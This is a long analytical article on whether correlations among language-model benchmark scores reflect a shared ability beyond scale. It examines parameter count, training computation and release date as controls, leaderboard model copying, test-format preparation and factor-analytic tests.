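BLOOM has more than five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B but was trained with about a tenth of the computation. This mismatch between parameters and computation is worse in samples that span several years. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Research that year on the model Chinchilla suggested that training on about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a given amount of computation, and recent models have about 20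 times that ratio.

A second problem is that mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. An analyst who controls for size has to choose between the total count and the active count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active. It is 20 times the size of Qwen2.5-32B by total parameters but about the same size by active parameters, and the two took nearly the same amount of training computation. Kimi K2, another mixture-of-experts model, has about 30 times as many total parameters as active ones.

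Models also differ in how much computation they spend while answering. Many can reason at length before they reply, and users can often choose how much effort the model makes. Changing this setting changes a model's scores but not its parameter count, training computation or release date. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard that lists each setting separately. One of Zhu's predictive models estimated scores on a benchmark of paid professional tasks. Its second most important predictor was whether the AI model reasoned before answering, and parameter count contributed little.

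Developers usually keep the parameter counts of the most capable models secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The United Nations University's summary of the report points out that reported counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while independent estimates of training computation have kept rising. Training computation is also hard to find out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on their openness, lists training data and training computation among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

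### How much scale can survive the subtraction

Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.64 only because both depend on true scale. Each must then correlate with true scale at 0.8. Suppose also that parameter count captures 47% of the variation in true scale and has no other connection with the scores. It then explains 0.64 × 0.47, or 30%, of the variance in each benchmark. By the partial correlation formula, removing it leaves

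(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.49

Kearns found almost exactly this. A residual correlation of 0.48 is therefore compatible with no shared ability beyond scale.

The earlier calculation was the same, except that it used a general factor instead of true scale. Size explained 47% of that factor, and the result was also 0.48. The scores and parameter counts fit both accounts equally well, so choosing between them requires other information, such as how much data and computation went into each model.

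A figure of 47% is quite realistic. Epoch AI's table lists both parameters and training computation for 34 models released between 2022 and 2025. Across these models, the logarithm of parameter count explains about 49% of the variance in the logarithm of training computation. Parameter count might follow computation more closely on the leaderboard that Kearns used, because most of its entries are variants of a smaller number of base models from a narrower period. Training computation is also only one way to define true scale.

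One can turn the calculation around and ask what correlation would remain after removing true scale, given that parameter count explains about 30% of the variance in each benchmark. The answer depends on how well parameter count measures scale:

| Share of variation in true scale that parameter count captures | Correlation left after removing true scale |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.42 |
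| 70% | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 47% | 0.00 |

Using a moderately good measure of scale distorts the result only a little, but the result changes quickly once the measure's quality falls below about 70%. The assumed quality of the measure can therefore affect the result more than any of the choices about curves and ranks.

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduces this to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, in which 60% of the variation is noise, reduces it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the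 correlation that remained after controlling for these ratings was statistically significant 92% of the time.

A larger sample makes such false findings more likely, because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 48%, compared with the intended 5%, for 3,000 observations with correlations of 0.3 and 60% noise. The narrow margin of error from 4,395 models therefore does not prevent false findings. If the quality of a measure is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values, as in the table above.

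Controlling for a poor measure is usually better than not controlling at all. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, prove that under certain conditions the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted one and the truth. The main conditions are that the measure depends only on the true confounder and unrelated noise, that the measure rises with the confounder, and that the confounder affects each of the other two variables in a consistent direction. The proof concerns the effect of a treatment that people either receive or don't, so it applies to benchmarks only by analogy. If the conditions held, the true correlation after removing the effect of scale would be at most 0.48.

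They probably hold only in part. Parameter count is one component of scale, and Cai and colleagues found that it matters more for some abilities than for others. Random error in the benchmark scores also lowers residual correlations, while a poor measure of scale raises them. So 0.48 is more likely to be too high than too low, but it isn't a strict upper limit.

A close fit between size and scores doesn't show that size is an adequate control either. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) traces the remaining bias in a simple linear case to the strength of the confounder, the noise in its stand-in, and how closely the stand-in is related to the explanatory variable. A closer relationship can even increase the bias if the amount of variation in the explanatory variable that the stand-in doesn't explain stays the same. *Identifying Causal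 Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) explains that an analyst who has only one stand-in needs outside information about its errors to remove the bias completely. Published token counts provide some of that information for open models.

### Using training computation

Training computation is the obvious replacement for size because it reflects both parameters and data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used it to study about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, mostly of open models. To estimate what a developer can achieve with a given amount of computation, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the top of the score distribution instead of the average. At each level of computation, about 98% of models should score on or below the curve.

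They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, between mid-2024 and March 2025. For BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR, the share of new models below the old curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was competition mathematics, where more than the intended 2% of new models exceeded the old curve. So, at least for the best models on the other four benchmarks, release date added little to the prediction of scores once computation was known.

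Parameter count did much worse over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. *Densing Law of LLMs* found a similar trend in older models, estimating that about every three months, a model with half the parameters could match the current best. If an analyst pools old and new models and subtracts only the effect of size, the newer ones will tend to have positive residuals on both benchmarks. The residuals will then correlate even if mathematics and knowledge improved for entirely different reasons.

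Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the six leaderboard benchmarks. The first three components captured about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with training computation, while the second and third were almost flat. The researchers conclude that progress from computation is concentrated along a single dimension.

This fits the idea that scale contributes a large part of what all benchmarks share. It also suggests that a model's relative strengths, such as being better at mathematics than at following instructions, come mostly from something other than scale. But it doesn't show that the first component is only scale. Showing that would require knowing how much the component varies among models with the same training computation, which a curve through the top 2% doesn't measure.

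The result need not conflict with Kearns's, in which all three large factors rose with size, because the methods would produce this difference even from the same data. The first principal component captures most of what scale contributes to all the tests, whereas Kearns's factors were allowed to correlate, so each can contain part of it.

Computation is still an incomplete measure of scale. Zhang and colleagues count only the computation used to train the base model, so all its fine-tuned versions get the same value regardless of further training. They found that this further training matters most for competition mathematics and following instructions. Among closed frontier models with known computation, scores on GPQA's hardest questions rose clearly with computation, but scores on two mathematics tests did not. Controlling for pretraining computation would therefore remove very little of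 the variation in those mathematics scores.

Even so, using computation as the measure of scale would directly test the worked example. If computation is the true scale behind BIG-Bench Hard scores and nothing else connects those scores, it should explain about 64% of the variance in a typical subtask, compared with about 30% for size. Zhang and colleagues have already estimated the computation behind many models on the same leaderboard. The analysis by Cai and colleagues, which controlled for both size and training tokens, makes it unlikely that the correlation would vanish after controlling for computation, but the worked example shows that it could easily fall well below 0.48.

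### Using release date

When developers publish neither parameter counts nor computation, release date is often the only available variable related to scale. It affects correlations because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that the effect is especially strong when few models have scores on both benchmarks. It gives FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as one case where this helps explain high correlations even though current models differ.

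Zhu removed the effect of date from the scores of much newer models than Kearns had studied, using a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. After dropping models with too few results, Zhu had 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.79.

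Four of the benchmarks are what Zhu calls economic, because they imitate paid work or tasks that require tools:

- GDPval compares the quality of models' work on professional tasks.
- Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- τ³-Banking tests multi-step banking work.
- τ²-Bench tests the use of tools while dealing with a simulated customer.

The other eight cover science, knowledge, programming, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure anything the others don't, and wrote down four hypotheses with numerical thresholds in advance. File records show that the plan was written 59 minutes before the data was downloaded, though Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards.

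Parallel analysis supported one factor. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed, while the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor always holds 100% of the common variance. The first factor held 74.5%. When its scores were plotted against release date, an S-shaped curve fit with an R² of 0.505 and a straight line with an R² of 0.477.

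Zhu then subtracted a straight-line date trend from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The plan required a drop of at least 15 points, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with no drop or with one twice as large.

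The near miss matters little, because the threshold came from a misreading. Zhu thought Kearns had lowered a dominant factor's share from 72% to 41% by correcting for scale, but the drop came from transforming the scores, as the comparison of Kearns's four models showed. Zhu acknowledges the mistake in an appendix.

The result also depends a lot on the sample:

| Sample | Variables removed | Fall in the first factor's share |
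|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | Date | 14.9 points |
| 89 distinct base models | Date | 24.1 points |
| 58 configurations with known training computation | Date | 16.5 points |
| The same 58 | Date and training computation | 9.3 points |

The plan originally called for one entry per base model, which would have passed the threshold. Zhu treated the larger sample as primary because it gave the more cautious result. Reducing the sample from 96 entries to 89 also raised the first factor's initial share from 74.5% to 90.2%, which is too large a change for that share to be a reliable way to measure the effect of date.

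The first factor's share of common variance is also an insensitive measure. Before the adjustment, the three factors accounted for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of common variance, where one unit is the variance of a single benchmark. If adjusting for date removed 47.7% of the first factor and nothing from the other two, the first would shrink to 4.07 units and its share would fall to 60.5%, close to the 59.6% that Zhu found. This calculation is rough, because the share and the R² come from different rotations of the factors, but it shows that date could account for nearly half of the first factor while lowering its share by only about 15 points.

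### Does computation add anything to date?

Removing both training computation and release date gave a smaller fall (9.3 points) than removing date alone (16.5 points). Zhu concludes that computation adds little once date is known, and suggests that the two predictors split their shared variance because later models are also larger.

That explanation doesn't work, because two overlapping predictors together always remove at least as much variance from each benchmark as either does alone. Overlap only makes it harder to separate their effects. The first factor's share can still fall by less when both are removed, because it is a proportion. If computation also explains part of the second and third factors, removing it makes those factors smaller, and the first keeps a larger proportion of what remains. With only 58 models, chance may also have affected the result. Comparing the average residual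 correlation before and after adding computation would have been a better test.

Zhu doesn't report that average for date either, but it can be roughly estimated. If a single factor produces the mean correlation of 0.79 and date explains 47.7% of that factor's variance, date explains about 38% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing date would then lower the mean correlation to about 0.66. Zhu's adjusted factors also remained closely related. The third, on which a physics benchmark had by far the highest loading, correlated at 0.67 with the first (mainly agentic and practical tasks) and at 0.72 with the second (mainly academic tasks). So these benchmarks share a great deal beyond a linear date trend.

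### One index or several factors?

The hypothesis that economic benchmarks would form their own factor also failed. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis again supported a single factor. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of broad knowledge (0.69) and another programming benchmark (0.82) also loaded on it, so the factor was not exclusively economic.

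Zhu's last test predicted models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other 11. Zhu estimated the factors using some of the models, then predicted the scores of the rest, and compared the results with predictions from a single index, the mean of the other benchmarks. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small to avoid overfitting, three factors had a mean squared error 0.037 lower than the index (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). They explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for the index.

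The advantage was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench. It was slightly larger, at 0.048, for the eight non-economic benchmarks. The test therefore suggests that the whole set contains more than one dimension, but it does not show that economic tasks are special. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time, so when an economic benchmark was left out, the other three could still help predict it.

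The result reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predict by sorting models into groups. Three factors increased the error by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Both methods did worse than ridge regression even with the single index, and 96 models give them little data for learning how to combine three factors. These are good reasons to prefer the linear result, but the plan didn't specify a method in advance, so the evidence for several dimensions is modest.

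In the same test, release date and the available information about scale explained 46% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, while the mean of the other scores explained 77%. The difference may reflect an ability beyond scale, but it may also be partly because the mean score is a better measure of scale than anything the developers have published, since most of the parameter counts are secret.

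### What removing date also removes

Newer models have better training data, better algorithms and more effective post-training. Zhu points out that the part of the scores that follows release date therefore includes real progress. If researchers find a training method that improves models' general reasoning, and every developer adopts it within a few months, subtracting the date trend removes much of that improvement. The analysis then misses a shared ability, which is what it is supposed to detect.

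But a common trend doesn't prove that such an ability exists. Epoch AI notes that scores would look much the same if developers worked on each skill separately and improved them all at once. Adjusting for release date doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Removing the date trend leaves much of the effect of scale in place. Meta released Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-70B on the same day, and the larger one took almost ten times as much training computation. A date trend predicts the same score for both, so the larger model will tend to have positive residuals, and the smaller one negative residuals, on every benchmark where scale improves scores. These differences could account for part of the estimated correlation of 0.66 that remains after removing date.

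The right control depends on the purpose. For choosing between models, Zhu recommends comparing those released at about the same time, since knowing that this year's models beat last year's doesn't help a buyer. To find out whether benchmarks measure a shared ability beyond scale, it would be better to use open models at the same reasoning setting and subtract the effects of parameters and training tokens together. An analyst could then repeat the analysis with release date included. If the correlation hardly changed, it would matter little whether progress in training methods is treated as part of ability or removed. If it fell sharply, the difference between the two results would show how much of the shared variation depends on that choice.

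## Models that share a base, a training recipe or a test format

Even after an analyst subtracts the effects of parameter count and training tokens, the residuals could correlate for reasons other than a broad ability. Many models on public leaderboards are near copies of one another. Some developers train their models on material that resembles the tests, and a model that handles a particular answer format well scores higher on every test that uses it.

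### Two hundred models, two independent cases

Pretraining is expensive, so most people who submit to a leaderboard fine-tune someone else's base model or merge several fine-tuned versions of it. The resulting models inherit most of the base's strengths and weaknesses. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) traced the base of 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Qwen2.5-14B alone was the base for 332 entries.

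Suppose a sample contains 200 models with 7 billion parameters, of which 100 are fine-tunes of a strong base and 100 are fine-tunes of a weak one. The strong base scores 10 points above the scaling fit on a logic test and on a history test, and the weak base scores 10 points below it on both. Fine-tuning then shifts each model's two scores by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points. The gap between the bases contributes a covariance of 100, and each test has a total variance of 125, so the residual correlation is 0.80.

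For a correlation of 0.80 across 200 models, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.84. But these models are all fine-tunes of two bases, so the correlation rests on only two independent cases. If the base that was better at logic had been worse at history by the same amount, the correlation would have been −0.80. With gaps this large between the bases, the sample shows a strong positive or negative correlation even if the two skills are unrelated. Among the fine-tunes of either base alone, the correlation is zero.

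The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise correlation. If every base has m variants and the two tests are unrelated, it is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ_X × ρ_Y)

where n is the number of models, and ρ_X and ρ_Y are the shares of the residual variance on each test that come from differences between bases. In the example both shares are 0.8, so the 200 models are worth about three.

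The same formula gives an idea of the uncertainty in Kearns's residual correlation of 0.48. Suppose the 4,395 models came from 100 bases with about 44 variants each, and bases again accounted for 80% of the residual variance. The sample would then give about as much information as 154 independent models, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.59 instead of 0.46 to 0.50. The interval would be wider still if a few bases had far more variants than the rest.

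Copying makes individual correlations unreliable, but it doesn't make them more likely to be positive. If bases had unrelated strengths on the 19 subtasks, some pairs of subtasks would correlate positively by chance and others negatively, and the average would be close to zero. An average of 0.48 therefore means that some bases score better than others of their size on most of the subtasks, for some reason other than copying.

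### What the leaderboard's labels explain

Hardy and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in scores on the same leaderboard goes with different labels:

| Source of variation | Number of groups | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 6 | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 878 | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 119 | 4.2% |
| Deployment | 61 | 1.9% |

The benchmark share reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. A contributor is a Hugging Face account, subdivided by whether its models and their bases are still available. Architecture means the type and generation of the underlying network, and deployment covers the kind of tuning, merging and numerical precision. The remaining 42% comes from combinations of these labels and from unexplained variation.

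Contributors mattered more than architecture under coarser and finer groupings too. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data, computing budgets and tuning methods. The 4,281 models fall into 878 groups, an average of about five per group, so the contributor effect probably includes some peculiarities of individual models.

A second version of the breakdown, which includes model size, gives a rough estimate of the residual correlation across all six benchmarks. After removing each benchmark's difficulty and its own trend with size, about 47% of the remaining variance comes from differences between groups of models that affect all the benchmarks equally. If the benchmarks had equal variances, their average residual correlation would be about 0.47. This is almost the same as Kearns's figure, although these six benchmarks are far more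 varied than the BIG-Bench Hard subtasks and two of them require written answers.

Hardy and colleagues dealt with repeated entries by including a random effect for each contributor in their regression of abilities on size. This effect is an adjustment shared by all of a contributor's models, so ten similar models from one account count for less than ten independent ones. The contributor effects explained 3.0% of the variance in abilities after controlling for size and tuning.

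That is only a partial solution, because many accounts fine-tune the same popular base models, and the regression still treats the resulting models as independent. Hardy and colleagues had no such control in the earlier step, when they compared six factor structures and chose the bifactor model.

### Comparing variants of the same base

Jin and colleagues treated the base model as the confounder. They first ran a separate principal component analysis on the variants of each of the eight most common base models. For five of these, the first three components described almost the same patterns across the six benchmarks. The patterns for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were clearly different, so pooling all models in one analysis mixes different patterns together.

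The researchers then looked for abilities that affect one another in a fixed order:

1. For each base, find three statistically independent influences on its variants' scores.
2. Find one way of combining the six benchmarks into three abilities that works for every base. Each ability may depend on those before it and on one influence of its own.
3. Try every possible order and keep the one that fits best.

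The method worked best for four base models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. It produced three abilities in order: a general ability that mostly reflects BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, then instruction following, then mathematics. Jin and colleagues interpret this order as a causal chain, in which improving an earlier ability also improves the later ones.

The published weights imply that general ability and mathematics correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 among variants of the same base. These variants have essentially the same size and pretraining, so neither can explain the correlation. Differences in fine-tuning are the obvious candidate. However, a careless fine-tune can damage many of a model's skills at once, which would produce a positive correlation even if gains in one skill did not carry over to another.

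The evidence for the causal order is weaker. The ability labelled instruction following combines the IFEval and MATH scores, with weights of 0.93 and 0.77, so some of its connection with mathematics comes from the MATH score itself. Jin and colleagues' project page also describes a check with two more base models, both with 3 billion parameters. In that check, the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the link from instruction following to mathematics held up better.

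The study also found that an S-shaped curve in pretraining computation, adjusted for fine-tuning, explained 57% of the variance in overall BIG-Bench Hard scores. If computation were the only thing connecting the subtasks, it should explain about 97%, because averaging many subtasks cancels most of what is peculiar to each. Combined with Kearns's original correlation of 0.64, the 57% implies that a correlation of about 0.42 would remain after controlling for computation. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different selections of models, but it suggests that controlling for computation instead of size would lower the figure of 0.48 modestly.

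### Preparing models for the tests

A developer can make a model better at a type of test without showing it the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. For example, some developers add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, and others choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers don't consider this cheating, but developers do it to very different extents.

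They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare newer and older models at equal pretraining computation, they fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is computation, c_e is the point at which scores start to rise, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage. It was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, or about 7 and 19 percentage points.

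Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to 0.005 on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained the most, often rising from chance level to well above it.

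The researchers also created the gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups further, which removed the difference.

Differences in how models were prepared can produce a residual correlation between two tests as different as MMLU and GSM8K. If half the models in a sample are newer, their advantages of 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K add about 35 squared percentage points to the covariance of the residuals, even if nothing else connects the tests. After all the models receive the same fine-tuning, the contribution is about 0.06.

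The GSM8K result doesn't prove that the newer models' advantage was superficial, because 600,000 mathematics problems teach mathematics as well as test-taking. A second experiment separates the two better. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format: the model never sees a list of options, and the software picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also presented the same questions in multiple-choice format:

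| Test | Gap in cloze format | Gap in multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The questions were the same, so the large gaps must come from skill at multiple choice rather than knowledge. Conversely, the newer models' advantage on MMLU nearly disappeared in cloze format. They apparently didn't know much more than older models trained with the same amount of computation, but they were better at choosing the letter of the correct answer.

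Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the problem extends to five of the six benchmarks on the leaderboard Kearns used, including BIG-Bench Hard, so some of the 0.48 is probably due to preparation. A developer's training recipe may also affect the scores of more recent models. Epoch AI's second component could be an example, since the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

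### Tuning that moves several scores at once

Instruction tuning is another source of shared variation. Developers often combine it with a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model.

In Hardy and colleagues' bifactor regression, models with the leaderboard's label for chat templates and instruction tuning scored 1.82 higher on the specific factor for IFEval and 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR. For comparison, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may impair the flexible reasoning that MuSR tests, but the MuSR effect had a reliability of only 0.47 across samples of questions, compared with 0.99 for the IFEval effect.

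Raw scores show little sign of such a trade-off. Jin and colleagues compared four base models with the average of their instruction-tuned versions, leaving out those specialised in mathematics. The table gives the percentages before and after tuning:

| Base model | IFEval | MATH | GPQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 53 | 5 → 11 | 33 → 30 | 37 → 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 61 | 23 → 33 | 32 → 30 | 44 → 42 |
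| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 82 | 29 → 55 | 40 → 32 | 45 → 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 57 | 13 → 17 | 36 → 34 | 44 → 42 |

MuSR scores fell by 2 to 4 points for three bases and rose by 3 for the other. IFEval scores changed much more, and MATH rose for all four bases while GPQA fell. In a sample that mixes tuned and untuned models, tuning therefore raises the residual correlation between IFEval and MATH and lowers the correlation of each with GPQA. The general factor could absorb some of the increase, and a researcher might mistake the decrease for a conflict between abilities.

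Tuning can raise a model's mathematics scores without improving its mathematics because, as Jin and colleagues point out, the model also has to understand what a problem asks for and put its answer in the required form. To test this, they fine-tuned the four base models on roughly 500 examples of IFEval-style instructions. IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points. MATH scores rose by 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3 for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed the same for Llama-3-8B and fell by 1 for Gemma-2-9B. Better instruction following alone therefore seems to improve mathematics scores little, and most of the larger gains in the table probably come from other parts of the tuning.

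Other kinds of post-training affect the general factor directly. Merged models scored 0.54 higher on it than pretraining-only models of the same size, which is about the increase that Hardy and colleagues' slope predicts for 3.3 times the parameters. Merged models will therefore tend to have positive residuals on all six benchmarks, which adds to the residual correlation unless the analysis controls for model type.

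### Removing the effect of shared origins

The simplest remedy for copying is to keep one entry per base model. This makes the remaining models much closer to independent, but it discards the sample's information about post-training, and the result may depend on which variant the analyst keeps. The analyst must also know each model's base. The leaderboard has a column for this, but according to Jin and colleagues, the model listed there is usually a fine-tuned version of another model.

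An analyst who wants to keep all the models can subtract from each model's score the average for all variants of the same base, then correlate the differences. In the example with 200 models, this lowers the correlation from 0.80 to zero. The subtraction removes the effects of size and pretraining without a scaling fit, but it also removes any broad ability that the base gained in pretraining. The family effects estimated by Cai and colleagues still include that ability.

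Resampling by family gives a more realistic margin of error. The analyst draws whole families at random, with replacement, keeps all the models in each, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. With the two bases in the example, half of the draws contain only one base and give a correlation near zero, while the other half contain both and give about 0.80. This wide spread correctly reflects how little evidence the sample provides. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a related correction, treating each model family as one group when they calculated standard errors. Neither method changes the estimate itself, so popular bases still dominate it. Differences in preparation also remain, and removing them requires equal fine-tuning or a change of test format.

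The cleanest remedy is to train models specifically for the comparison. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models using 25 mixtures of training data, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Each model was meant to train on 100 tokens per parameter, but most of the repeat runs below 1 billion parameters stopped early. Fully trained models of the same size therefore also have the same number of training tokens and the same training computation.

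Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small experiments can identify good training data. They ranked data mixtures using models with 150 million parameters. In about 80% of pairs, the higher-ranked mixture was also better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Differences between mixtures are thus fairly consistent across sizes, at least for the average score on ten benchmarks.

One could also use the suite to study residual correlations. Scale doesn't vary among the models with 1 billion parameters, so one could correlate any two benchmarks across the 25 mixtures without a scaling fit. A positive correlation would mean that data that improves one skill tends to improve the other. All ten benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the main results use the cloze format, which avoids much of the problem with multiple-choice skill.

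Such a study would have limited precision. With 25 independent mixtures, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.48 would run from 0.10 to 0.74, and these mixtures are not fully independent because several are variations on the same source. Scores also vary between seeds, with a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks for some mixtures. If the true differences between mixtures had a standard deviation of 3 points and each run added 2 points of noise, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.35 in single runs and 0.44 after averaging three runs. The models are also tiny by current standards, so a result at 1 billion parameters might not hold for much larger models.

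## What the remaining correlations say about distinct capabilities

Among models of the same size, those that are better at one task still tend to be better at others. Differences in scale that weren't measured and test preparation explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Quite different causes can produce the same correlations, so what we can infer about models' abilities from the rest depends on how size and other causes produce the scores.

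### How size could raise every score

Size could affect benchmark scores in at least three ways:

- Size raises each score separately. A larger model might store more facts, which helps in a history exam, and keep track of more steps, which helps in arithmetic, even if the two skills are unrelated.
- Size alone determines a shared ability, which raises all the scores.
- Size is one of several causes of the shared ability. Better training data might be another.

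If size raises each benchmark score separately, the correlations disappear after controlling for size. They also disappear if size alone determines a shared ability that raises all the scores, because models of the same size then have the same amount of that ability. A residual correlation of zero therefore wouldn't rule out a shared ability.

If all the benchmarks still correlate positively after controlling for model size, that suggests a shared ability with causes other than size. It doesn't prove it, because another factor could raise each score separately. For example, training on more text could improve history and arithmetic scores for unrelated reasons, just as increasing model size could.

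### How large the residual correlation should be

Suppose that size affects the tests only through the shared ability, and that the ability accounts for the same share, L, of the variance in every test. Let s be the share of the ability's variance that size explains. Any two tests then correlate at L, and size explains L × s of the variance in each. The partial correlation formula gives a residual correlation of

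(L − Ls) / (1 − Ls) = L(1 − s) / (1 − Ls)

The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's data. They mention in passing that size explains 25% of that factor, which would make the residual correlation 0.49/0.84, or 0.59. A share of 35% fits their detailed results better and would make the residual correlation 0.55.

| Share of the ability that size explains | Residual correlation if L is 0.656 |
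|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.59 |
| 35% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Size could explain three quarters of the shared ability and still leave a correlation of 0.32 between tests after controlling for size. So the ability could come mostly from size even when the remaining correlation is clearly positive.

Real tests depend on the ability to different degrees. For two tests with loadings λ_i and λ_j, the residual correlation is

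λ_i λ_j (1 − s) / √((1 − λ_i² s)(1 − λ_j² s))

With s at 25%, two tests with loadings of 0.9 should have a residual correlation of 0.76, and two with loadings of 0.5 should have one of 0.20. If the tests share a single ability, the pairs with the highest loadings should therefore remain the most correlated after controlling for size, which is a stricter prediction than a positive average residual correlation.

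### Does size act through the shared ability?

If size affects scores only through a shared ability, its effect on each test must be proportional to the test's loading on that ability. Suppose one standard deviation of the ability is worth 10 points on one test and 5 on another. If a tenfold increase in size adds 6 points on the first test, it should add 3 on the second. If size instead raises each score separately, its effects need not follow this ratio.

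Geneticists use the same test to check whether an outside trait is related to several other traits only through a common factor. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (de la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob, 2025) compares a model with one path from the outside trait to the factor with a model that has a separate path to each of the other traits. If the second model fits much better, the outside trait must affect some of the others directly. Large samples can make trivial deviations significant, so the method also calculates the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the factor predicts, and by default ignores gaps below 0.10.

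One of their examples uses three measures of genetic risk for Alzheimer's disease, based on patients' diagnoses, mothers' histories and fathers' histories. The factor common to all three had a genetic correlation of −0.08 with educational attainment. The measure from mothers' histories didn't fit the predicted pattern, and allowing it a direct link to education doubled the factor's correlation with education to −0.16. In a study of model size, a benchmark of factual knowledge could distort the result in the same way if larger models gain more knowledge than their general ability would suggest.

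The test only works if the shared ability also varies for reasons other than size. If only size connects the benchmarks, factor analysis will recover size as the general factor, and each benchmark's loading will be its correlation with size. The slopes will then be proportional to the loadings whether or not size acts through a shared ability. To avoid this, an analyst should estimate the loadings from the residuals. If the residual correlations are all zero, no analysis of the scores alone can show whether size acts on each benchmark separately or through a shared ability.

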